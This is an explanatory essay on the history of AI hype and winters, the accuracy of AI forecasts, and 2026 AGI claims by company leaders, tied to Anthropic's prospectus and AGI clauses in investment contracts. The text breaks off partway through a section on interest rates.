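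Missed predictions around 2020 did not lead to an AI winter. According to The Economist's *An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in*, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that it was "quite obvious that we should stop training radiologists". Medical schools continued to train them. Tech Brew's *Despite Tech Challenges, AI Is Not Experiencing a "Winter" in 2020* (2020) noted that AI's proponents had expected machines to be able to take over driving or diagnosis by then. Some researchers told the BBC that a winter might be close, according to Scoop's *AI winter is another turn of the hype cycle*, but investment in AI soon reached new records.

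Histories also leave out whole areas of research. In *Semantic Web and Software Agents*, Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025) compared 16 charts of AI's ups and downs. Together the charts present 1995 to 2010 as a winter. None mentions the Semantic Web, a plan to label web pages so that programs could understand them and carry out tasks for users, although research on it boomed from 2000 to 2010. A 1996 article warned that firms ignoring such software agents might be committing "commercial hara-kiri", but its author conceded three years later that expectations had been too high. The promise was missed, but Pitkäranta and Hyvönen studied publications, so it isn't clear whether funding fell too. Their combined chart can also mislead, because they stretched every chart to run from +10 to −10, which makes a mild dip in one look as deep as a collapse in another.

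### A proof instead of a missed date

Early neural networks are another case that is hard to place. Muehlhauser quotes a textbook account in which funding for them "soon dwindled to almost nothing" after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book in 1969 on the limits of perceptrons, the simplest kind. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant b, and answers yes if the total is positive. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer yes when exactly one of them is 1. The weights w₁ and w₂ would have to satisfy four conditions:

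- neither input is 1: b < 0
- only the first is 1: w₁ + b > 0
- only the second is 1: w₂ + b > 0
- both are 1: w₁ + w₂ + b < 0

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b > −b. Since b is negative, w₁ + w₂ + b must be positive, and the fourth condition can't hold. So no choice of weights works, however long the machine trains. Networks with more layers can do the task, but in 1969 nobody had a good general way to train them.

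In *The Mathematics of AI Winters*, Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026) argue that limits like this made the leading methods of each period fragile, but that the theorems did not cause the winters by themselves. Their caution is justified, because the limits also hold during booms. One of their examples, a 1992 proof that training even a tiny network can be impractically hard in the worst case, still holds while investors are spending more on neural networks than ever. Such limits can help explain why a promise failed, but not why funding was cut when it was.

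### Fusion power

Missed dates have not ended funding for research on fusion power, which would generate electricity by joining light atoms. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades. Governments were still paying for the research 70 years later. The builders of ITER, an international experimental reactor in France, moved its start from 2016 to 2025 and then to 2034, and its members kept paying through both delays.

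Fusion funding has been cut, but the cuts don't closely follow missed deadlines. Congress reduced the American fusion research budget by about a third in 1996, during a general drive to lower the federal deficit. The National Ignition Facility in California kept its funding after missing a 2012 target for ignition, the point at which fusion releases more energy than the lasers deliver to the fuel. It reached ignition in December 2022. Unlike ARPA's robot Shakey, the facility has a second use. The United States studies nuclear weapons there without exploding them, so the government had a reason to keep funding it even if ignition was late.

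### How promises become obligations

Sociologists of expectations study how promises affect people before anyone knows whether they will be kept. In *Promising technology*, van Lente (1993) argued that promises turn into requirements. A researcher makes a promise to win support, the sponsor writes it into a plan, and other people come to depend on the plan. The researcher then has to deliver what was at first only a hope. A later article by van Lente and colleagues, quoted in Nerlich (2017), describes the result as "mutually binding obligations and agendas".

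Strategic Computing fits this well, since promises meant to persuade Congress turned into demonstrations that the engineers had to pass.

The word "mutually" matters because the sponsor is bound too. An official who has defended a project in public will look foolish if it closes, and may prefer to pay for another two years. This could explain why Georgetown's grant rose after its missed deadline and why GM kept funding Cruise for five years after 2019. But a theory that can explain both a cut and an increase doesn't predict either. To be useful here, it would have to predict when the obligation lapses. Researchers could test, for example, whether it lapses when a new official arrives.

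### Why researchers outbid each other

Researchers may exaggerate even if they know that it will hurt the field. Suppose two laboratories compete for a grant worth 10 million, and the sponsor can't check their forecasts. If both make equally bold promises, each has an even chance of winning. If only one exaggerates, it has a 90 per cent chance. Each exaggeration later costs both laboratories 1 million in lost trust. Their expected gains, in millions, are:

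| | Laboratory B is careful | Laboratory B exaggerates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory A is careful | A 5, B 5 | A 0, B 8 |
| Laboratory A exaggerates | A 8, B 0 | A 3, B 3 |

Whatever B does, A gets 3 million more by exaggerating than by being careful, and so does B. Both therefore exaggerate and end up with 3 million each, although they would have had 5 million each if both had been careful. Moravec describes much the same trap as a "web of increasing exaggeration". Wilson thinks that realistic expectations would do the research community little harm compared with a collapse of public interest, but accepts that one careful researcher is unlikely to change how the public sees the field.

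The pressure to overpromise depends on competition for funding and on a sponsor who can't judge the promises. ARPA's speech researchers promised less than the agency had asked for and still got the money.

### The Gartner hype cycle

The best-known picture of boom and disappointment is the "hype cycle", a five-stage curve that the research and consulting firm Gartner introduced in 1995. A new technology attracts attention, expectations rise to a peak, and then they fall into a "trough of disillusionment". After that, people slowly learn what the technology is good for, and it settles into ordinary use.

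The evidence for this curve is mixed at best. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites a 2020 study by Kaivo-Oja in which most of 151 emerging technologies followed the curve. But Dedehayir and Steinert found inconsistencies when they looked for the pattern in Gartner's own technology databases (*The hype cycle model*, 2016). Gerard points out that smartphones appeared on the recovery slope in 2006 without ever having been at the peak. He also quotes the investor Michael Mullany, who reviewed twenty years of the charts and came to believe that the typical technology does not follow the curve. Mullany thinks it seems to because people remember selectively.

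In August 2024 The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* extended Mullany's work and estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through the whole cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. If both figures are right, the four in ten that recover make up a fifth of all technologies, so about half of all technologies never enter the trough. Cloud computing, for example, spread without a bust. These estimates are rough because they rely partly on Gartner's judgements about where to place each technology, but they give little support to the idea that recovery follows disappointment.

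The curve also tracks expectations, which can fall while funding rises. In 2025 The Economist's *Welcome to the AI trough of disillusionment* reported that the share of companies abandoning most of their generative-AI pilot projects had risen from 17 to 42 per cent in a year. Yet Esade's *Has the AI hype peaked?* describes a study that found no trough in venture investment, new start-ups or use of the technology.

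### How accurate the forecasts were

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, studied 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for machines of roughly human ability. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. Under that rule, I. J. Good's "c. 1994 ± 10" counts as 1994, so a cautious forecast looks the same as a confident one.

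Many of the forecast dates for human-level AI were 50 years or more apart. About a third of the forecasts classed as expert (21 of 62) and 13 of the 33 others put it 16 to 25 years ahead. One popular explanation is that such a date is close enough to make a researcher's work seem important but too distant for anyone to prove it wrong during their career. The data gave little support to a rival theory, that forecasters expect AI just before their own deaths. Only 12 of the 55 forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

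By 2012, 15 of the 95 forecasts had come due, and all 15 had failed because no human-level machine existed yet. The other 80 could still turn out right or wrong, so these figures don't give a success rate for the forecasts as a whole.

Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts did no better than anyone else, came from a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that they had misread a spreadsheet column, which recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether the person making it was an expert. Some people, including Good and Moravec, were therefore in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. In a new analysis by Armstrong, 54 per cent of researchers working specifically on general AI predicted it 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 per cent of other AI researchers. This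 suggests that those working on general AI were more optimistic, though the numbers are small.

The sample is also narrow. Muehlhauser examined 65 individual forecasts from a version of the same collection and found that 46 came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Other researchers might have predicted quite different dates.

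Forecasts of narrower abilities have been more accurate. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked a 2016 survey of AI experts and found they had placed six milestones too early and six too late. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) judged that forecasts of human-level AI were probably decades too optimistic, especially those that people volunteered. Surveys include people who would never volunteer a prediction, but sponsors mostly hear volunteered forecasts, often from people seeking their funding.

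## What AI company leaders now say about AGI and when it is due

In 2026, sponsors hear most of their forecasts from the heads of the companies that need their money. These executives talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work. Most of their dates for its arrival fall within the next three years, and two prominent executives think it is already here.

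### What they mean by AGI

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Google DeepMind uses the term for a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder and one of the first people to use the term, also describes a lower standard, "minimal AGI", which an AI meets if it can do the mental tasks people can typically do. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, prefers the phrase "powerful AI". His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes it as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone for days or weeks. Elon Musk usually uses "AGI" to mean an AI smarter than the smartest human.

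A machine could meet one of these definitions and fail another. For example, a program could do the work of most accountants, lawyers and programmers but be unable to learn a new card game by watching two people play. It might satisfy the definition in OpenAI's charter, but it would fail DeepMind's.

The difference became a public argument in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, also said AGI had arrived and pointed to Astra. Legg disagreed with both men in a Financial Times interview, which 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026) summarises in Chinese. He found Astra impressive but thought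 it did not meet even OpenAI's definition.

Brockman offered no test that could settle the matter. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used similar language earlier in the year. In a Forbes profile quoted in Techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, he said that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", and a few days later said he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one". Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. That seems fair for these two statements, but less so for Legg's forecasts, which include a definition, a date and a probability.

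Altman has also tried to avoid the term AGI. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reports that in October 2025 he called it "hugely overloaded" and said he would rather aim for an automated AI researcher by a stated date than look for a definition that satisfied everyone.

### The dates, and how they have moved

| Speaker and latest date | Target | Deadline | Stated confidence | Earlier deadline |
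| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altman, August 2026 | AGI | End of 2026 | None reported | 2030, for "extraordinarily capable" models (said in 2025) |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | "Strong progress" | The same (said in 2025) |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Powerful AI | 2027 or 2028 at the earliest | "Could" | 2026 at the earliest (said in 2024) |
| Demis Hassabis, DeepMind, 2026 | AGI with the full range of human abilities | 2028 or 2029 | None reported | 2030 to 2035 (said in 2025) |
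| Legg, November 2026 | Minimal AGI | Before 2028 | 65%, provisional | 50% by 2028 (said since 2011) |
| Musk, January 2026 | AI smarter than any human | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | "Might" for 2026 | 2025 (said in 2020) |

Hassabis has brought his date forward the most. For much of 2025 he said AGI was five to ten years away. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala) reports that in 2026 he came to expect it within two or three years. DeepMind seems to be planning for this. In September it opened an institute to study what should follow AGI, which the company thinks is close (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

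Legg's date has hardly moved in 15 years. In a 2011 interview he put the chance of human-level machine intelligence at 10 per cent by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050. In September 2026 he still gave 50 per cent by 2028. Two months later, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026), he raised the figure to 65 per cent. His optimism may have grown by more than those 15 points, because "before 2028" excludes 2028 itself, which "by 2028" can include.

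Musk has moved his predicted dates both later and earlier. In July 2020 he expected AI to be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In 2022 he said he would be surprised if AGI had not come by 2029. In April 2024 he thought an AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive the next year, or within two years, and in January 2026 he moved that to the end of 2026 or 2027.

Amodei's earliest date for powerful AI has slipped by about a year. He wrote in 2024 that it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In January 2026 he wrote that it could be one to two years away, or much further.

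Altman's predictions are the hardest to follow because his target keeps changing. In December 2024 he guessed that AGI would come sooner than most people thought and would "matter much less" (Heath, The Verge). In September 2025 he told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be very surprised if by 2030 no model could do things that people cannot (Fortune (2025)). By August 2026 he was giving the end of that year as the date for AGI, according to *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026) in the Chinese technology publication 新智元.

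Some AI company leaders give much later dates or none. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now heads Safe Superintelligence, said in November 2025 that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. A month later Arvind Krishna, the head of IBM, put the chance of reaching AGI with current technology at 0 to 1 per cent. Yann LeCun thinks language models will not reach AGI, and left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist to start a company based on a different approach. These men have interests too. LeCun needs investors to doubt the leading method, and IBM isn't competing to build the largest models.

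### Claims that have already come due

| Claim | Deadline | Verdict | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Musk, 2020: AI vastly smarter than humans | July 2025 | Missed | The best models then failed about half of software tasks that took a skilled person two hours or so |
| Amodei, 2023: over an hour's talk, a model could seem like a well-educated person | August 2026 | Met | Chatbots manage this on most subjects |
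| Musk, 2024: AI smarter than the smartest human | April 2026 | Missed | A month earlier, leading models scored under 1% on puzzles that ordinary people could solve |
| Altman, January 2025: AI agents may "join the workforce" | End of 2025 | Partly met | Programmers were using agents, but few companies had changed much |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed | Roughly true at Anthropic, but not in the industry |
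| Amodei, March 2025: AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 | Missed | Not yet true even at Anthropic |
| OpenAI, October 2025: an intern-level AI researcher | September 2026 | Met | OpenAI's agents do well-defined research tasks under direction |
| Brockman, September 2026: OpenAI has reached AGI | Immediate | Too vague | He gave no test |

Amodei's statement that powerful AI could come "as early as 2026" is also vague. If it doesn't arrive by the end of the year, he will not have been wrong, because he allowed for a much longer wait. Altman's remark that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, quoted by Fortune (2025), is vague too, since two thousand days run out in 2030 and five thousand in 2038. In December 2026 Altman said that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe (Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing',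 Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026)), which nobody could check.

OpenAI's own records are part of the evidence on whether agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps on their own, joined the workforce in 2025. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that at the start of 2026 its median researcher, ranked by use, was using coding agents only modestly. If agents had barely changed the work of a typical OpenAI researcher by then, they can't have changed most other companies much. By August 2026 the median researcher was using them every day, and that use would have cost more than $600 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Altman was early by perhaps half a year, at least for his own staff.

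The table lists a selection of well-known claims, so the proportion that came true means little. But the two that did were modest, and nobody has yet clearly met a deadline for building a machine that surpasses people in general.

### The research intern

OpenAI (2025) announced two goals in an October livestream. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted to have AI research interns by September 2026 that could "meaningfully accelerate" the company's researchers, and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Altman called both dates plausible but said the company had missed earlier goals "miserably".

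On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal, an AI research intern. It used the term to mean a system that does clearly specified research tasks under a person's direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. Altman repeated the announcement at a developers' conference that month (Constantin (2026), in *‘We now have an AI research intern’*).

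OpenAI published several measurements with the announcement. By mid-August its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation. That figure measures running time, so it doesn't mean that agents were doing three-quarters of the research. The agents' success rate on researchers' requests, a more direct measure, generally rose between January and July on both easy and hard tasks. In more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone still had to step in at least once. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

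Gear Live (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, measured the result and published the assessment. The definition may also have become easier to meet. Heaven, in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, described the planned intern as able to work independently, whereas the September version works under human direction. But OpenAI met the goal on time as originally worded, because the livestream had promised only an assistant that sped researchers up, and human interns also work under direction.

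The 2028 goal is much more demanding because the system would have to deliver larger research projects by itself, but it still isn't AGI in DeepMind's sense. Pachocki said it was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI" (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*), and he told Heaven he did not expect systems "as smart as people in all ways" by 2028.

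### How much of the code AI writes

Judgments of Amodei's best-known forecast can depend heavily on what people count. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, he said the world was three to six months from the point where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code". He added that AI might be writing essentially all of it within twelve months.

In October 2025, a month after the later deadline, Amodei said the 90 per cent figure was "absolutely true now" inside Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. In January 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson said the company-wide share was between 70 and 90 per cent. Amodei and the spokesperson could both have been honest if they were counting differently.

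Suppose a company's programmers write 20,000 lines of code in a month and its AI writes 180,000. AI has then written 90 per cent of the code. But most of the AI's lines are single-use scripts or discarded drafts. If the product includes all 20,000 human lines and only 40,000 of the AI's, AI has written 67 per cent of the code that customers use.

Outside Anthropic the forecast clearly failed. Daniotti and colleagues (2026), in *Science*, estimated that AI wrote 29 per cent of the Python functions that American programmers posted on GitHub, a site for sharing code, at the end of 2024. That share would have had to triple in nine months to reach 90 per cent by September 2025. Alphabet, which builds its own AI models and had a strong reason to use them, told investors in October 2025 that AI was generating nearly half of its code. The average software company was probably not far ahead of Alphabet.

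Amodei's forecast was about the whole world, not just his own company, so it missed its date. He was much closer on the direction, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. A forecast that AI's share would stay near 30 per cent would have been further off.

Even if AI writes 90 per cent of code, it may save programmers much less than 90 per cent of their time. If typing code takes 30 per cent of an engineer's week and AI takes over nine-tenths of it, the engineer saves 27 per cent of the week and can do about 1.4 times as much work (1 ÷ 0.73). OpenAI similarly expects that the tasks hardest to automate in its own research will take up more of people's time and become the main bottleneck.

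### What outside measurements show

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. METR reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that horizons on its mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public model had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

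The deadline for OpenAI's automated researcher was then 16 months away. At METR's rate, the horizon would double 4.4 times by then, to about 590 hours. That is almost 15 working weeks, long enough for a research project of some size. If progress slowed to one doubling every seven months, the average pace METR had found for 2019 to 2025, the horizon would be about 130 hours, or a little over three working weeks, which would probably be too short for such a project.

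A model that succeeds half the time is still hard to leave alone. As a rough guide, suppose the chance of a fatal mistake is the same in every hour of a task. The chance of finishing a task of t hours is then:

0.5^(t ÷ 27)

With a 27-hour horizon, the model would finish 80 per cent of tasks that take a person 8.7 hours. It would reach 99 per cent only on tasks that take a person less than 24 minutes. METR's tasks also have answers that someone can check, unlike much office work.

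ARC-AGI-3 puts the player into an unfamiliar game on a 64-by-64 grid without explaining the rules or the aim. The first level may take five moves and the sixth fifty. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game, but leading models scored under 1 per cent. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that by November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 per cent with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent with the standard one.

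A model's score depends heavily on its setup. In August, Huang cited a perfect score by Nvidia when he said that AGI had been achieved "for many tasks". According to 新智元, Nvidia had used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 without changing the model. It added a memory that lasted the whole game and a second program that detected when the first was stuck in a loop, and the score rose from 30.16 to 100 per cent. François Chollet, who created the test, objected that Nvidia had solved only the public practice games. The jump still suggests that the models had fallen short partly because they lacked memory and supervision, which engineers can add from outside.

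AI has gone furthest in mathematics. In November 2026 an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) describes the disarray among mathematicians. In early December Anthropic published a proof by Claude that settles another famous question, the invariant subspace problem (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026). Amodei's description of powerful AI included proving unsolved theorems, and AI reached that ability in 2026, his earliest date. AI still could not work alone for weeks in most fields, judging by METR's figures and by how often OpenAI's researchers still have to intervene.

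### Why an expert panel expects to wait until about 2050

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports dates roughly 20 years later than Hassabis's. In April and May 2026, the institute asked a panel when AI would beat the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predicting events) answered 2047.

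Much of the difference could come from the word "every". Suppose AI had a 95 per cent chance of meeting the standard in each of 100 occupations by 2030. If the chances were independent, the probability of it meeting the standard in all 100 would be 0.95^100, or 0.6 per cent. In practice, AI would tend to reach the standard in many occupations together, so the true probability would be higher, but the date would still depend on the last occupation. Legg's minimal AGI needs only the abilities of a typical person, who isn't in the top tenth of any profession.

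Forecasts can depend heavily on how a question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), an earlier survey, asked some researchers when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when machines could do the same for every occupation. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, but the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. That 69-year difference is more than three times the gap between Hassabis's forecast and the panel's.

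Different definitions probably don't explain the whole gap, though they could. Hassabis's standard is also high. He has proposed an "Einstein Test", which would require a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 to come up with general relativity. Someone who expects AI to pass this test before 2030 very likely also disagrees about the pace of progress with someone who expects AI to reach the top tenth of every desk job in 2050.

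The panel may be too cautious. It answered before Astra, the Riemann proof and most of the progress on ARC-AGI-3. In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the same institute, superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both did so in July 2025. But Olympiad problems have answers that someone can mark, and AI has improved fastest on that kind of work.

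### How this differs from 1957–1970

Like Simon and Minsky, today's forecasters need money for the work they are forecasting, but they need far more. They also define their goals just as loosely, so Brockman's "AGI era" would be as hard to prove wrong as Minsky's "substantially solved".

The evidence behind AI forecasts is much better now than in 1957, when Simon admitted that successful programs were "still very few" and nobody had a measured trend to extend. More than a billion people now use AI, and METR and others can measure how fast it is improving. That trend may not continue, and the measurements cover software better than law or management.

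Early forecasters also tended to move their dates later as time passed. I. J. Good moved his by 16 years between 1962 and 1970. Hassabis, by contrast, has moved his closer. Legg's 2011 forecast was 17 years ahead, within the range of 16 to 25 years that Armstrong and Sotala found to be common. He has kept to it, and it is now almost due. Most of the current deadlines will probably arrive while the people who set them are still in their jobs.

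Another difference is that some of the forecasters now want to go more slowly. On 30 November 2026 Altman called for limits on how smart superintelligent AI can become relative to people. The same day, Landymore reports, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and would in future wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build others. A delay sets a company back, so it is better evidence that Amodei believes his own forecasts than a statement in an interview would be. Six weeks is a fairly small setback, though, and a sincere forecaster can still be wrong. Simon was wrong but sincere, and said forty years later that he would make his predictions again.

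### Whether anyone could see the promise fail

Investors may never agree that a promise of AGI was missed. A company leader whose deadline is approaching can declare success, as Brockman did, and nobody can prove them wrong.

Stating a probability makes a forecast more honest but no easier to refute. If minimal AGI hasn't arrived when 2028 begins, Legg can point out that he gave it a 35 per cent chance of not arriving. One way to grade such forecasts is to square the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Legg's 65 per cent would score 0.12 if he is right and 0.42 if he is wrong, while a guess of 50 per cent would score 0.25 either way. The method works well over dozens of forecasts, but Legg has made only one that matters here.

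Agreed tests would help, but they soon stop being useful, as ARC-AGI-3 nearly did in eight months. Passing the Einstein Test would convince almost anyone, but a failure would be harder to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models train on, so the model might have failed because it had too little training text.

OpenAI's goal of having an automated researcher by March 2028 is probably the easiest of the major goals to check. The company has published how often people intervene in its agents' work and how little of the planning the agents do. If researchers still step in on most long tasks in the spring of 2028, and still choose nearly all the projects, OpenAI will not have an automated researcher in the sense Pachocki described in 2025. Outsiders will be able to see this if the company keeps publishing those figures and doesn't change the definition.

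## How AGI claims are tied to today's investment, and how investors have reacted to disappointments

If AGI doesn't arrive on time, the effect on AI funding will depend on why investors bought in. Those who expected machines to replace most office workers by 2028 will probably care if Altman misses a date he predicted for AGI, while those who bought shares because companies already use AI to write software may not.

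### Anthropic's prospectus

The clearest evidence comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. Shareholders can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so it deserves more trust than an interview. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic’s S-1*, gives these sales figures, the last of which comes from a presentation to investors:

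| Period | Revenue |
| --- | --- |
| 2023 | $41 million |
| 2024 | $386 million |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion |

In the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million, its first in the six quarters the prospectus covers. It therefore has a product that people pay for, which Haigh thinks the early AI laboratories most lacked.

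About 80 per cent of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Many of its customers can cut back or leave at short notice, so Anthropic could lose sales quickly. In June it had contracts for about $10.8 billion of future revenue and commitments to buy and lease as much as $750 billion of computing. Anthropic tells investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet those commitments.

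Much of Anthropic's business also depends on its next model. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, finds that models no more than six months old bring in over 80 per cent of revenue. If progress stopped everywhere, most customers would presumably keep using the last good model, so sales wouldn't fall by 80 per cent. The danger is that a rival keeps improving after Anthropic stops. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the company admits its success depends largely on developing the best models. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models, four times the $2.4 billion it spent on serving customers.

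Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company is making a larger bet. He describes its core plan as "closing the loop", meaning AI that builds better AI, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. If he is right, shareholders are relying on something close to the automated researcher that OpenAI has promised for 2028. But according to a risk factor quoted by Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic's models already write much of its code and increasingly do its research. The company could gain a lot by having them do more of this work, without ever automating all of it.

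Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the filing by SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI company xAI (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The most quoted warning is that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a long list is weak evidence of how likely they think each risk is. Still, Anthropic warns investors both that its models may improve faster than its safety measures and that it may pay for computers it doesn't need.

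### How much growth the share price needs

Anthropic went public on 19 November, and investors valued it at about $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day, according to the Associated Press. If an established company is worth 25 times its yearly profit, Anthropic would need a profit of $70 billion a year to justify that price. That is more than its total sales, which were running at $67 billion a year in the third quarter.

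If Anthropic eventually keeps a quarter of its sales as profit, it would need sales of $280 billion a year, about the same as Microsoft's in its 2025 financial year. Anthropic's sales grew by 45 per cent in the third quarter. At that pace they would reach $280 billion in less than a year, but at 10 per cent a quarter they would take almost four years, and investors would want more in return for waiting.

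So the share price depends heavily on growth that hasn't happened yet, but that growth doesn't require a machine that can do everything a person can. Anthropic could sell $280 billion of AI a year while Amodei's country of Nobel-level minds remained years away. But anything that slowed the models' progress would both lower the share price and make his forecast less likely to come true.

Disappointed shareholders would have little power to make Anthropic spend less on research. A company owned by Anthropic's founders holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust generally chooses most of the directors. The hedge fund TCI faced a similar obstacle when it tried to make Alphabet cut Waymo's losses.

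### Contracts that mention AGI

Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI used to include a clause that would end Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, so Microsoft stood to lose financially if OpenAI succeeded. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause's wording on OpenAI's website from July 2019, when Microsoft first invested.

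The clause needed a definition of AGI, and OpenAI's board was originally supposed to decide when the company had reached it. In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to define AGI as systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* (Ticong, 2025) describes how the companies added independent verification in October 2025. OpenAI could then no longer end Microsoft's rights simply by declaring that it had reached AGI.

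Six months later the companies dropped the clause. OpenAI (2026) announced the amended agreement on 27 April and said it gave both sides more certainty. According to The Decoder, Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, and OpenAI pays it a share of revenue until 2030. Brockman's statement in September that OpenAI had reached AGI therefore didn't affect Microsoft's licence. Microsoft would also keep its licence if OpenAI failed to reach AGI, though that failure could reduce the value of its large shareholding in OpenAI.

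Amazon's investment in OpenAI may still depend partly on an AGI milestone. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, starting with $15 billion. During negotiations, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) cited a report that the other $35 billion would depend on OpenAI either reaching an AGI milestone or moving to go public.

According to the filings for the final deal, which GeekWire examined, Amazon can buy the remaining shares at any time and must buy them if OpenAI goes public or a certain milestone is reached. Amazon redacted the definition of the milestone in the public version, so it could be AGI, a sales target or something else. Altman has said that OpenAI isn't making new deals that stop when it reaches AGI, but that doesn't rule out AGI as the milestone here, because reaching it would trigger a payment rather than end the deal. The definition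 may not matter much, since Parekh says OpenAI is now expected to go public in 2027, which would trigger the payment whatever the milestone is.

### What interest rates suggest

Economists have looked for signs of AGI in interest rates as well as in the shares of AI companies. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them more. A standard approximation is:

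r ≈ ρ + γg

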